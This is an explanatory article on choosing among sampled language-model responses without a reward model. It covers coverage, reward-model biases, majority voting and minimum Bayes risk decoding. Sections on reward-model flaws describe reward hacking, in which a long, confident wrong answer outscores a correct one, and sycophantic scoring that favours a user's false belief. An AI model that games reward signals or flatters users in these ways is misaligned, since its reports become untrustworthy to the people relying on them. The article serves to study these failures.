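# Choosing among sampled responses without an external reward model

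## Picking one response from many, and why reward models are not always trusted

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can give many different responses to one prompt. If the prompt has a definite answer, some responses may be right and others wrong. If it asks for advice or a story, some will be better than others. Developers therefore run the model several times and return one response, chosen by a rule called a selector. The selector is usually a reward model, which is a second model trained to score responses. Researchers have also proposed selectors that don't use a reward model. Most of these rely on agreement among the responses, or on signs of how confident the first model was in each one.

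Responses to the same prompt can vary because a language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token is drawn at random. At each step, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how even the probabilities are. The software divides every logit by $T$ before applying the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. For example, three candidate tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at $T = 1$. The first token's probability rises to about 87% at $T = 0.5$ and falls to about 51% at $T = 2$.

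Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling. It gives essentially the same response each time, so it is a natural baseline but useless for producing a set to choose from. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) sampled 64 responses per question at a temperature of 0.6, with a common filter that keeps only the most likely tokens, those that together hold 90% of the probability.

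Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to use such a set. The system samples $N$ responses $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ to a prompt $x$, gives each a score $r(x, y_i)$, and returns the one with the highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \; r(x, y_i)$$

Picking one response from many does not change the model. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

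### Coverage, and why choosing is often the hard part

A selector can only choose among the $N$ sampled responses, so its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of questions for which at least one sample is correct. The table below gives an invented example with four arithmetic questions and five samples for each.

| Question | Correct answer | Five sampled answers | Correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
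| A | 12 | 12, 12, 9, 12, 10 | 3 |
| B | 40 | 40, 35, 40, 50, 30 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 1 |
| D | 150 | 120, 120, 180, 90, 120 | 0 |

Six of the twenty samples are correct, so returning one at random succeeds 30% of the time. Returning the most frequent answer solves A and B, which is 50% of the problems. Coverage is 75%, because every problem except D has at least one correct sample. C counts towards coverage, but its most frequent answer is wrong.

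Real models show the same gap, and it is often much wider. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, up to 10,000 times on each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, though some of that coverage may be luck, since a model with 10,000 tries can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Over the same range, accuracy with voting or a reward model rose by less than one percentage point at best, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

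*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested how accurate a selector has to be. It used a fixed set of 32 samples for each of 512 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, all generated by a model of about a billion parameters. A grader that knew the right answers picked a correct sample for 77% of the questions, which is exactly the coverage. Randomly flipping 10% of the grader's verdicts reduced accuracy to 53%. Flipping 30% reduced it to 29%, and flipping half reduced it to 21%, no better than not selecting at all. A grader that checked only whether the response had the right format also scored 21%.

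The drop at a 10% error rate is steep because wrong samples far outnumber correct ones on hard questions. If only one of 32 samples is correct, a grader that errs a tenth of the time passes about three wrong samples along with the right one, with no way to tell them apart. Small error rates therefore do the most damage on hard questions, which are also where selection can help most.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the shortfall the generation-verification gap. It equals coverage minus the share of questions on which the selector returns a correct response. In the table above, voting leaves a gap of 25 points.

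Researchers also evaluate a score directly by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a random correct response above a random incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The within-question version compares only responses to the same question, as a selector must. Across questions, a score can have a high AUROC just because it tends to be higher on easy questions, where more responses are correct.

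### How developers train a reward model

The standard recipe, as Lambert sets it out, begins with comparisons. Human labellers, or increasingly other language models, see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Developers then take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, $r(x, y)$. Training adjusts the whole so that the chosen response $y_c$ tends to score above the rejected one $y_r$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

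$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$ over the set of comparisons. This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

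The chosen response is only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong, so this method does not train the reward model on correctness directly. For mathematics and code, developers often train a variant on right-or-wrong labels instead, either for the final answer (an outcome reward model) or for each step of the reasoning (a process reward model). These variants do learn from correctness directly, but someone still has to supply the labels.

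### The complaint against them

The first problem with reward models is the money and computation they require. Lambert says a smaller contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks, and that much of the data companies buy never reaches a final model. Kang and colleagues point out that a reward model often needs as many parameters as the model it judges. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, beating a simple majority vote can take 10 to 128 times the computation per query. Anyone can download a ready-made reward model instead of paying to train one, but its makers may never have seen the model whose responses it must judge.

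A reward model learns from particular prompts and writers, and is less accurate on others. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that one reward model picked the better response 72.3% of the time on familiar material. Its accuracy fell modestly, to 65.69% when some words in the responses were replaced with random ones and to 70.29% when the prompts were translated. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) is closer to ordinary use, with prompts that each call for a particular style. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong open reward model, picked the better-fitting response in about 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

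The most discussed fault of reward models is that they learn unintended preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. It measured how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, then changed something irrelevant.

To test the effect of length, they padded correct solutions to grade-school problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest of the five reward models could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions at normal length, yet it scored the padded correct ones above the incorrect ones at a high rate. Several newer models instead penalized padded solutions so heavily that short incorrect ones could score higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

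All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure." Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

The test for agreement added a wrong answer, suggested by the user, to the prompt. Reward models favoured the user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right, depending on the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) found a similar effect with a different design. On roughly 30–40% of prompts that contained a user's false belief, responses that agreed with the belief scored higher on average than responses that corrected it.

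Formatting can also bias reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of paragraph breaks as one of five style features that can sway a score. Lambert traces many of these biases to the labellers, who like agreement and tidy layout themselves and rarely have instructions that warn against favouring them.

Rewarding length is not always a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of the link between length and reward reflects real content, since a longer answer can tell the reader more. On reasoning problems, though, longer responses tend to be wrong more often. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), incorrect responses were longer than correct ones for nearly every model. A preference for length that helps somewhat in chat would therefore make it harder to pick correct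 answers to reasoning problems.

### How a wrong answer wins

Suppose question C in the table is "A straight fence 30 metres long has a post every 5 metres, including one at each end. How many posts does it have?" There are six gaps, so there are seven posts. The one correct sample reads, in full, "Six gaps, so I think 7." One of the wrong samples is 300 words long. It restates the problem under a heading, divides 30 by 5 in a numbered list, checks the division by multiplying back, and concludes in bold type that the fence needs exactly 6 posts. A reward model that has learned to score long, neatly formatted, confident responses highly gives this one a higher score than the correct one, and best-of-N returns it.

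This is exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimization, in which the selector's score rises while true quality stays the same or falls. It can happen even if the model that wrote the long response was not optimized for the reward model's score. Drawing many samples and keeping the top scorer is enough, because some samples will happen to have whatever the reward model overrates.

More samples make this more likely. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N in effect reweights each response by its reward quantile (the share of the model's responses that score no higher) raised to the power $N - 1$. With 64 samples, a response at the 99th percentile of reward gets about 400 times the weight of one at the 90th. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the top of the reward scale, where a reward model can be badly wrong even if it does fairly well on ordinary pairs of responses.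 Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that such errors are often present, because the highest-scoring responses in a large set tend to be atypical and unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their tests, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-N, so the problems come entirely from the reward model's errors rather than from the method itself. Better reward models seem to make fewer of the errors that matter. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected on other tasks. The complaint is that a user with a new model and a new kind of prompt cannot easily know how far to trust the score.

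### Sorting the alternatives by the help they need

The selectors that avoid a reward model differ a good deal in what they use in its place.

- Some need nothing beyond the samples and the numbers that the model computed while writing them. Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer and requires only a way to tell when two answers are the same. Token-level certainty measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. It costs almost nothing extra, as Kang and colleagues stress, provided the user has access to those probabilities.
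- Others put a new prompt to the same model. In universal self-consistency (USC) the model sees all its samples and names the most consistent one. In self-evaluation it judges a response, and the probability it gives to a word such as "True" or "yes" serves as the score.
- Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the other samples. Something has to measure the similarity, and that can be a general text metric or an LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades text.
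- Probes need labelled data. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the internal numbers behind its output, and predicts whether a response is correct. Somebody must first train it on responses already marked right or wrong.

"Without an external reward model" is therefore a matter of degree. A reward model is a language model with a small scoring layer on its final hidden state. A probe is also a small scoring layer on a language model's hidden state, but training it leaves the language model unchanged. Its main advantages are that it is smaller and needs less labelled data. An LLM judge has usually been trained on human preferences, so it may well share the biases toward long and agreeable responses that the user hoped to avoid. The samples themselves are also influenced by a reward model if one was used to train the model that wrote them, as in reinforcement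 learning from human feedback.

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) defines a selector as "model-free" if it does not call an external reward model. This group includes voting, picking the response with the least uncertain token probabilities, and mixtures of the two. Other methods use a reward model but also compare the responses with one another. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add the MBR score to the reward, so that a high-reward response scores lower if it is unlike the model's other responses.

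## Voting on the final answer

Majority voting ignores everything in a response except the final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter over different wrong ones, so an answer that many samples reach separately is more likely to be right.

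The procedure has five steps.

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers. Wang and colleagues put a few worked solutions in the prompt, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Current reasoning models write long chains of reasoning without such examples.
2. Sample $N$ responses independently at a temperature above zero. Wang and colleagues drew 40 per question, at 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
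3. Extract the final answer from each response. Their worked solutions all ended with "The answer is" and the model usually copied the format, so for arithmetic a short program could take the first number after that phrase.
4. Normalize the answers, so that "1/2", "0.5" and "0.50" count as the same one.
5. Count the answers and return the most frequent, breaking ties at random or by a fixed rule.

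If $a_i$ is the answer extracted from sample $i$, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Despite the name, the winner doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any other answer. Some variants give each vote a weight, for example by how confident the model was in that sample.

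Steps 3 and 4 can distort the count. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. The number fell to four after Althoubi excluded responses that matched none of the options. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drops samples with no readable answer before the vote and breaks ties alphabetically. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, also drop unreadable samples and say that this helps some weaker models.

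The gains from voting were large for the models of 2022. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with a vote among 40 sampled responses. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it rose from 35.8% to 48.3%. Accuracy rose less on commonsense questions (79.0% to 80.7% on one benchmark) and with a much weaker model, UL2-20B (4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K).

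### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each sample gives the right one with probability $p$. A vote of three succeeds if at least two samples are right:

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.6$, a majority of three votes is correct with probability 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. The figure rises to 75.3% with 11 votes and about 98% with 101, passing 68.3% at five. At $p = 0.4$, adding votes lowers the probability, to 35.2% with three votes and about 2% with 101.

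Voting needs at least three responses to improve on a single one. Two responses either agree or tie, and if a coin toss settles the tie, the success rate is $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$, where $p$ is the success rate of a single response.

By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves this eighteenth-century result for machine classifiers. Human jurors may not be independent, since they hear the same speeches and talk to each other, but samples from one model on one prompt are independent draws. However, the model may not be right more than half the time on the question being asked. A model that is right 60% of the time on average could be nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on the rest, in which case voting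 would change very little.

### Many possible answers

Most mathematical questions have many possible wrong answers, so the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. A sample is equally likely to be right on either of the two invented questions below. Ties are broken at random.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, per sample | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong answers, per sample | 30%, 20%, 10% | 45%, 15% |
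| Vote of 3 is right | 44.0% | 40.6% |
| Vote of 100 is right | about 88% | about 29% |
| Vote of 1,000 is right | over 99.9% | about 4% |
| In the limit | always | never |

The values for three votes come from adding up the probability of every possible vote count, with ties shared out, as in the exact formula of *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). The limits follow from the law of large numbers. As the number of votes grows, each answer's share approaches its probability, so the most probable answer eventually wins. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this for language models.

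Ten samples include at least one right answer more than 99% of the time on both questions, so coverage would not distinguish them. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that coverage only requires the right answer to have some probability, while voting requires it to be more probable than any other answer. Techniques that make the samples more varied can therefore raise coverage without improving the vote, and can even make the vote worse.

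How fast the vote settles depends on the gap between the top two answers. Let $\Delta$ be the lead of the right answer over its strongest rival and $m$ the number of possible answers. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give the bound

$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le (m-1)\, e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$$

If a wrong answer leads by $\gamma$ instead, the chance that the vote is right is at most $e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$, so extra samples make the vote more consistently wrong. The bound depends on the square of the lead, so halving the lead means taking roughly four times as many samples for the same reliability. On Question 2, the wrong answer leads by only 5 points, so the vote's accuracy falls slowly as $N$ grows.

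An answer can have a safe lead with a small share of the votes. *CITE* (2026) describes real cases in which the top answer has only 20–30% of the probability and thousands of others share the rest. If none of those others has more than a percent or two, the top answer will win even when the vote is among fairly few responses. Li and Long note that their simple bound is too pessimistic in such cases.

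### Why accuracy levels off, and can fall

A benchmark score is an average over questions. As $N$ grows, the success rate of voting on each question approaches either 100% or 0% (barring exact ties), so the score levels off at the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most probable one. This is why the voting score barely changed in the experiment of Brown and colleagues while coverage rose towards 100%.

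Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, show that voting can miss correct answers that are among the samples. They sampled Llama 3.1 8B up to 99 times per question. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, a small ranking model did better with 18 samples than voting did with 99. However, the ranking model needs training on questions with known answers, which voting does not.

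Accuracy can also rise and then fall as more samples vote. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, traced this to benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers and samples are independent. Each sample is right 85% of the time on the 60% of questions that are easy, and 40% of the time on the rest. Majority voting raises overall accuracy from 67% with one sample to 71% with five, but accuracy then falls toward 60% as more samples are added, because voting makes the hard questions increasingly likely to be answered wrong.

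| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 69.7% |
| 101 | about 100% | about 2% | about 61% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

As votes are added, accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly because 85% is far from 50%. Accuracy on the hard ones falls slowly because 40% is close to 50%, so it takes many samples before the majority is reliably wrong. By five votes, accuracy on the easy questions can barely improve further, while accuracy on the hard ones is still falling.

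Chen and colleagues derive the best number of samples for such a mix. With a share $\alpha$ of easy questions and success rates $p_1$ (easy) and $p_2$ (hard), it is approximately

$$N^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

For the table above, this gives 5.2, which agrees with the peak at five. In their simulations with success rates of 65% and 10%, accuracy could instead dip first and then recover, because it fell quickly on the hard questions and rose slowly on the easy ones.

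Accuracy also rose and then fell with a real model, GPT-3.5, as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. The model chose one of four verdicts for each of 500 factual claims. On one easy claim, each sample had a 67% chance of giving the right verdict. On one hard claim, the chance was 34%, against 56% for one of the wrong verdicts, so a large vote was bound to fail. A curve fitted to accuracy at six sample counts between 2 and 100 predicted accuracy at the other counts well, which suggests that a developer could find the best number of votes without trying them all.

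Voting accuracy often improves with the number of samples, $N$, but not always. Komiyama and colleagues report a general increase with a few exceptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a recent textbook, still describes accuracy as improving monotonically with $N$, which is false as a general rule.

Bahuguna tested two small non-reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. Accuracy fell on most questions, but the averages rose because accuracy on a few questions improved by as much as 70 points.

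### What the method requires

The main requirement for voting is a short final answer that a program can extract and compare with others. Numbers, multiple-choice letters and names usually meet this requirement. Voting can't choose among essays because no two samples will match, so each will get one vote and the winner will be picked at random. Computer programs are also hard to compare, since two programs can behave identically but share almost no text. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems with a fixed set of answers, but suggest extending it to open-ended text if someone can define a good measure of agreement between two responses.

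The samples must also vary, which rules out greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues compared random sampling with beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial responses at each step. Voting over ten responses from UL2-20B scored 21.2% on AQuA with beam search and 25.3% with random sampling.

Wang and colleagues got most of their gains from the first five or ten samples. A question on which the first few samples all agree rarely needs more, so several methods decide during sampling when to stop. After each sample, the method by Komiyama and colleagues estimates how strong the evidence is that the leading answer is the model's most probable one, and it stops once the evidence passes a threshold. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed vote of ten, and an average of about ten matched that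 of a fixed vote of 100. Token use fell proportionally less than the number of samples, because sampling tends to stop early on questions with short responses.

Simple stopping rules also work. Li and Long stopped sampling when one answer led by three votes or after nine samples, whichever came first. With a small Qwen model on GSM8K, this matched the accuracy of a fixed 17-sample vote using roughly a third of the tokens. All of these stopping rules test whether the leading answer is the model's most probable one, not whether it is correct.

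### An answer, but no chosen response

Voting selects an answer, while best-of-N returns a whole response. The vote estimates

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x)$$

the total probability that the model reaches answer $a$ to question $x$ by any chain of reasoning $r$. Statisticians call this marginalizing over the reasoning. It adds together good arguments, bad arguments and lucky slips, as long as they end in the same place.

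Voting compares only final answers, so the reasoning behind a winning answer can be wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question asking whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sample correctly answered no but gave slightly wrong population figures for that city and Albany, New York. A vote counts that sample the same as one with accurate figures.

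Majority voting selects an answer, but it gives no reason to prefer any one of the samples that reached that answer. This is a serious limitation for a student who wants to learn the method or an engineer who has to check a calculation. A system that has to show its reasoning therefore needs a further rule. It could show a random sample from the winning group or use another selector to choose one.

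Ignoring the reasoning also has an advantage, because a response gets no extra weight for being long or sounding confident. In the fence example, the long wrong response and the short correct one count for one vote each, though the wrong answer still wins by three votes to one.

### Results with reasoning models

Reasoning models are right much more often on a single try than the models of 2022, which raises the question of whether voting still helps. Komiyama and colleagues tested 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly from 2025, with at least 80 samples per question. For four of the models, the table gives accuracy with one sample and their estimate of the limit with unlimited votes. AIME 2025 is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

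| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7% → 76.7% | 66.1% → 69.2% | 94.5% → 96.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% → 83.3% | 65.8% → 72.7% | 87.8% → 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% → 90.0% | 64.2% → 72.2% | 92.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% → 90.0% | 72.0% → 73.2% | 95.4% → 96.0% |

All 11 models gained 4 to 23 points on AIME 2025. With only 30 problems in the set, each is worth 3.3 points, so small differences between models mean little. The gains on MATH-500 were much smaller, mostly because the models had already solved nearly all of it. Pooling votes from different models can raise the limit further. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B reached 90.0% alone and a weaker Nvidia model reached 73.0%, but together they reached 93.3%, one more problem than GPT-OSS-20B solved by itself.

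Althoubi separates the effect of reasoning on the gain from voting from the effect of having fewer errors to correct. Four reasoning and four non-reasoning models each answered every question eight times. On MATH-500, voting added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but the reasoning models had far fewer errors to correct. As a share of the possible improvement, $(\text{acc}_8 - \text{acc}_1)/(1 - \text{acc}_1)$, both groups gained almost exactly a quarter. On four other benchmarks, the reasoning models gained more by this measure, 16.3% against 9.1%.

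Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that the technique has become wasteful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 problems with one sample and 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times as many tokens. For most uses, the improvement doesn't justify the extra tokens. But it eliminates four-fifths of the remaining errors, which could make it worthwhile where mistakes have serious consequences.

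Loo also reports that a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, got slightly worse on MATH-500 beyond 15 samples, and attributes this to stray wrong responses among the extra samples. This explanation doesn't fit a plain vote, where extra samples make an already likely answer more likely to win. Loo instead had a second model read the samples and choose the most consistent answer, and tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, so mistakes by the second model, or chance, seem more likely causes.

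More elaborate methods that use the same amount of computation have not clearly done better than voting. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) compared voting with methods such as sequential revision, in which the model repeatedly rewrites its own response, and found that these methods added very little for reasoning models.

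## Minimum Bayes risk decoding: choosing the response closest to the others

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the response that is most similar, on average, to the model's other responses. Majority voting is a special case that counts only exact matches. MBR decoding can also count partial agreement, so it works for translations and summaries too. Speech researchers were using it in the 1990s, long before self-consistency.

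### Deriving the rule

Suppose a system has to submit one translation of a sentence $x$, and a grader will compare it with a reference, meaning a translation by a competent human. The utility function $u(h, y)$ is the grade that candidate $h$ gets if the reference is $y$. Humans could translate the sentence in many ways, so let $P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference is $y$. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, recommends the candidate with the highest expected utility:

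$$h^* = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{y} P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)\, u(h, y)$$

Nobody knows $P_{\text{human}}$, so MBR decoding puts the language model's own distribution in its place. Nobody can add up over every possible text either, so the software averages over $N$ sampled responses:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(h, y_j), \qquad y_j \sim P_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

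Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of candidates. This average over random draws is a Monte Carlo estimate. The samples $y_j$ are pseudo-references, since each one stands in for the unknown human reference. The method's name comes from an equivalent version that minimizes expected loss, or Bayes risk, instead of maximizing expected utility.

The algorithm is short.

1. Sample $N$ responses independently and keep any duplicates. A text that the model is likely to write will appear more often, so the plain average already gives it more weight.
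2. Choose the candidates. Most systems use the same $N$ samples as candidates and as pseudo-references.
3. Compute the utility of every candidate against every pseudo-reference.
4. Average the utilities for each candidate, and return the candidate with the highest average.

Using the same samples as both candidates and pseudo-references is convenient but not always best. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) recommend using pseudo-references that represent the full range of what the model might write, and candidates only from the better part of that range. When they summarized news articles, they sampled the candidates at a temperature of 0.5 and the pseudo-references from the model's unchanged probabilities.

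As an example, take three responses, A, B and C, with these similarities:

| | A | B | C | Average with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.40 |

B has the highest average similarity because it is very similar to A and fairly similar to C. The formula above also compares each response with itself. Counting each of these comparisons as a similarity of 1 changes the averages to 0.70, 0.77 and 0.60 but not their order.

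Repeated samples can change which response is chosen. If the model had produced C three times, C's average with the other four samples would be 0.70 and B's would be 0.575, so C would win. The calculation doesn't measure whether B or C is a good response.

### Majority voting as a special case

Let the utility be 1 if two responses have the same final answer and 0 otherwise. The average for response $i$ is then

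$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]$$

which is the share of samples that gave the answer $a_i$. The highest average therefore belongs to the most frequent answer, as in majority voting. Bertsch and colleagues pointed out this identity, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that it still holds when the system discards responses with no readable answer.

In the fence example, the five answers were 6, 6, 7, 6 and 5. Each response that answers 6 scores 3/5, and the other two score 1/5 each. The three responses that answer 6 are tied, just as they are in a vote.

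If the utility is 1 when two whole texts are identical and 0 otherwise, the method chooses the most frequent text, which with enough samples is the most probable one. Choosing the most probable text is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. Greedy decoding and beam search approximate it.

The identity also helps explain why Wang and colleagues got better results by voting over random samples than over beam search outputs. Bertsch and colleagues note that the average estimates the model's distribution without bias only if the samples are random draws from it.

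Other utilities extend voting to responses that ordinary voting can't handle. For example, some researchers run computer programs on the same inputs and count two programs as agreeing if their outputs match.

### Why translation researchers returned to it

According to Bertsch and colleagues, MBR entered speech recognition and grammatical parsing in the 1990s and machine translation in the early 2000s. Systems of that period often stored their candidates in a lattice, a compact graph that can hold exponentially many word sequences. Researchers could find the exact best candidate in a lattice only when the utility was simple enough to break down word by word. Neural networks then replaced these systems, and most developers used beam search to look for the most probable translation.

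The most probable translation under a model is often useless. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search method guaranteed to find it, and for more than half the sentences in an English–German test set, it was empty. Beam search gave usable translations because it usually failed to find the most probable one.

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that much of this apparently serious fault in the models was due to the decision rule. The most probable text can still be very rare. Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.1% and gives 9,990 sensible translations 0.01% each. The empty translation is ten times as probable as any other, yet 99.9% of samples are sensible.

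Their measurements are consistent with this. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. For held-out sentences from the training data, 7% to 29% of sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, depending on the language pair. In those cases, an average of only about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty.

For 87% of the Sinhala sentences in the test set, all 1,000 English translations were different. A vote on whole translations would have been a 1,000-way tie, with an empty translation getting as many votes as any other. Under a similarity score, an empty translation scores low because it resembles none of the others.

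The first results from this approach were mixed. Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples and compared them with METEOR, a measure of word overlap that they also used to evaluate the output. On the test sets, the average score was 28.8 with MBR, 28.6 with beam search and 22.4 for a single random sample. MBR beat beam search on Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) and lost on German (34.4 against 37.1). Using the human reference to pick the best of the 30 samples would have scored 32.0, so better selection could have added up to 3.2 points.

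### What counts as agreement

The utility function determines which differences between responses matter. Researchers have mostly used four kinds.

Word-overlap measures count shared pieces of text. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words and penalizes short output, chrF uses sequences of characters, and ROUGE is common for summaries. These measures take little compute but are insensitive to meaning. For example, "The doctor was late" and "The physician did not arrive on time" have similar meanings but only one word in common.

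Embedding measures compare texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each text and that tend to be close together when meanings are similar. Some measures use one embedding for the whole response, while BERTScore and YiSi match individual words, so they can count "doctor" and "physician" as near matches. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) combines embeddings with ROUGE so that both meaning and wording count.

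Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a translation, given a reference. In MBR, another sample serves as the reference, so a high utility means roughly that a rater who took that sample as correct would also approve of the candidate. MBR with a learned metric therefore depends on human judgments, much as a reward model does, although the user can download the metric already trained.

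An LLM judge can also supply the utility, as in Wu and colleagues' work on chat. The judge grades one response using another as the reference answer. It can detect that two long responses make the same points in a different order, but every comparison requires running a language model.

The best evidence on which kind of utility to use in translation comes from human ratings. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence and selected one with each of several utilities. Professional translators then marked the errors in the selected translations. A major error counted for 5 points, a minor one for 1 and minor punctuation for 0.1. The table gives the average points per segment, so lower is better.

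| Selection | Kind of utility | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | none | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| MBR with BLEU | word overlap | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| MBR with chrF | character overlap | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| MBR with YiSi | embeddings | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | learned | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | learned | 1.66 | 0.27 |

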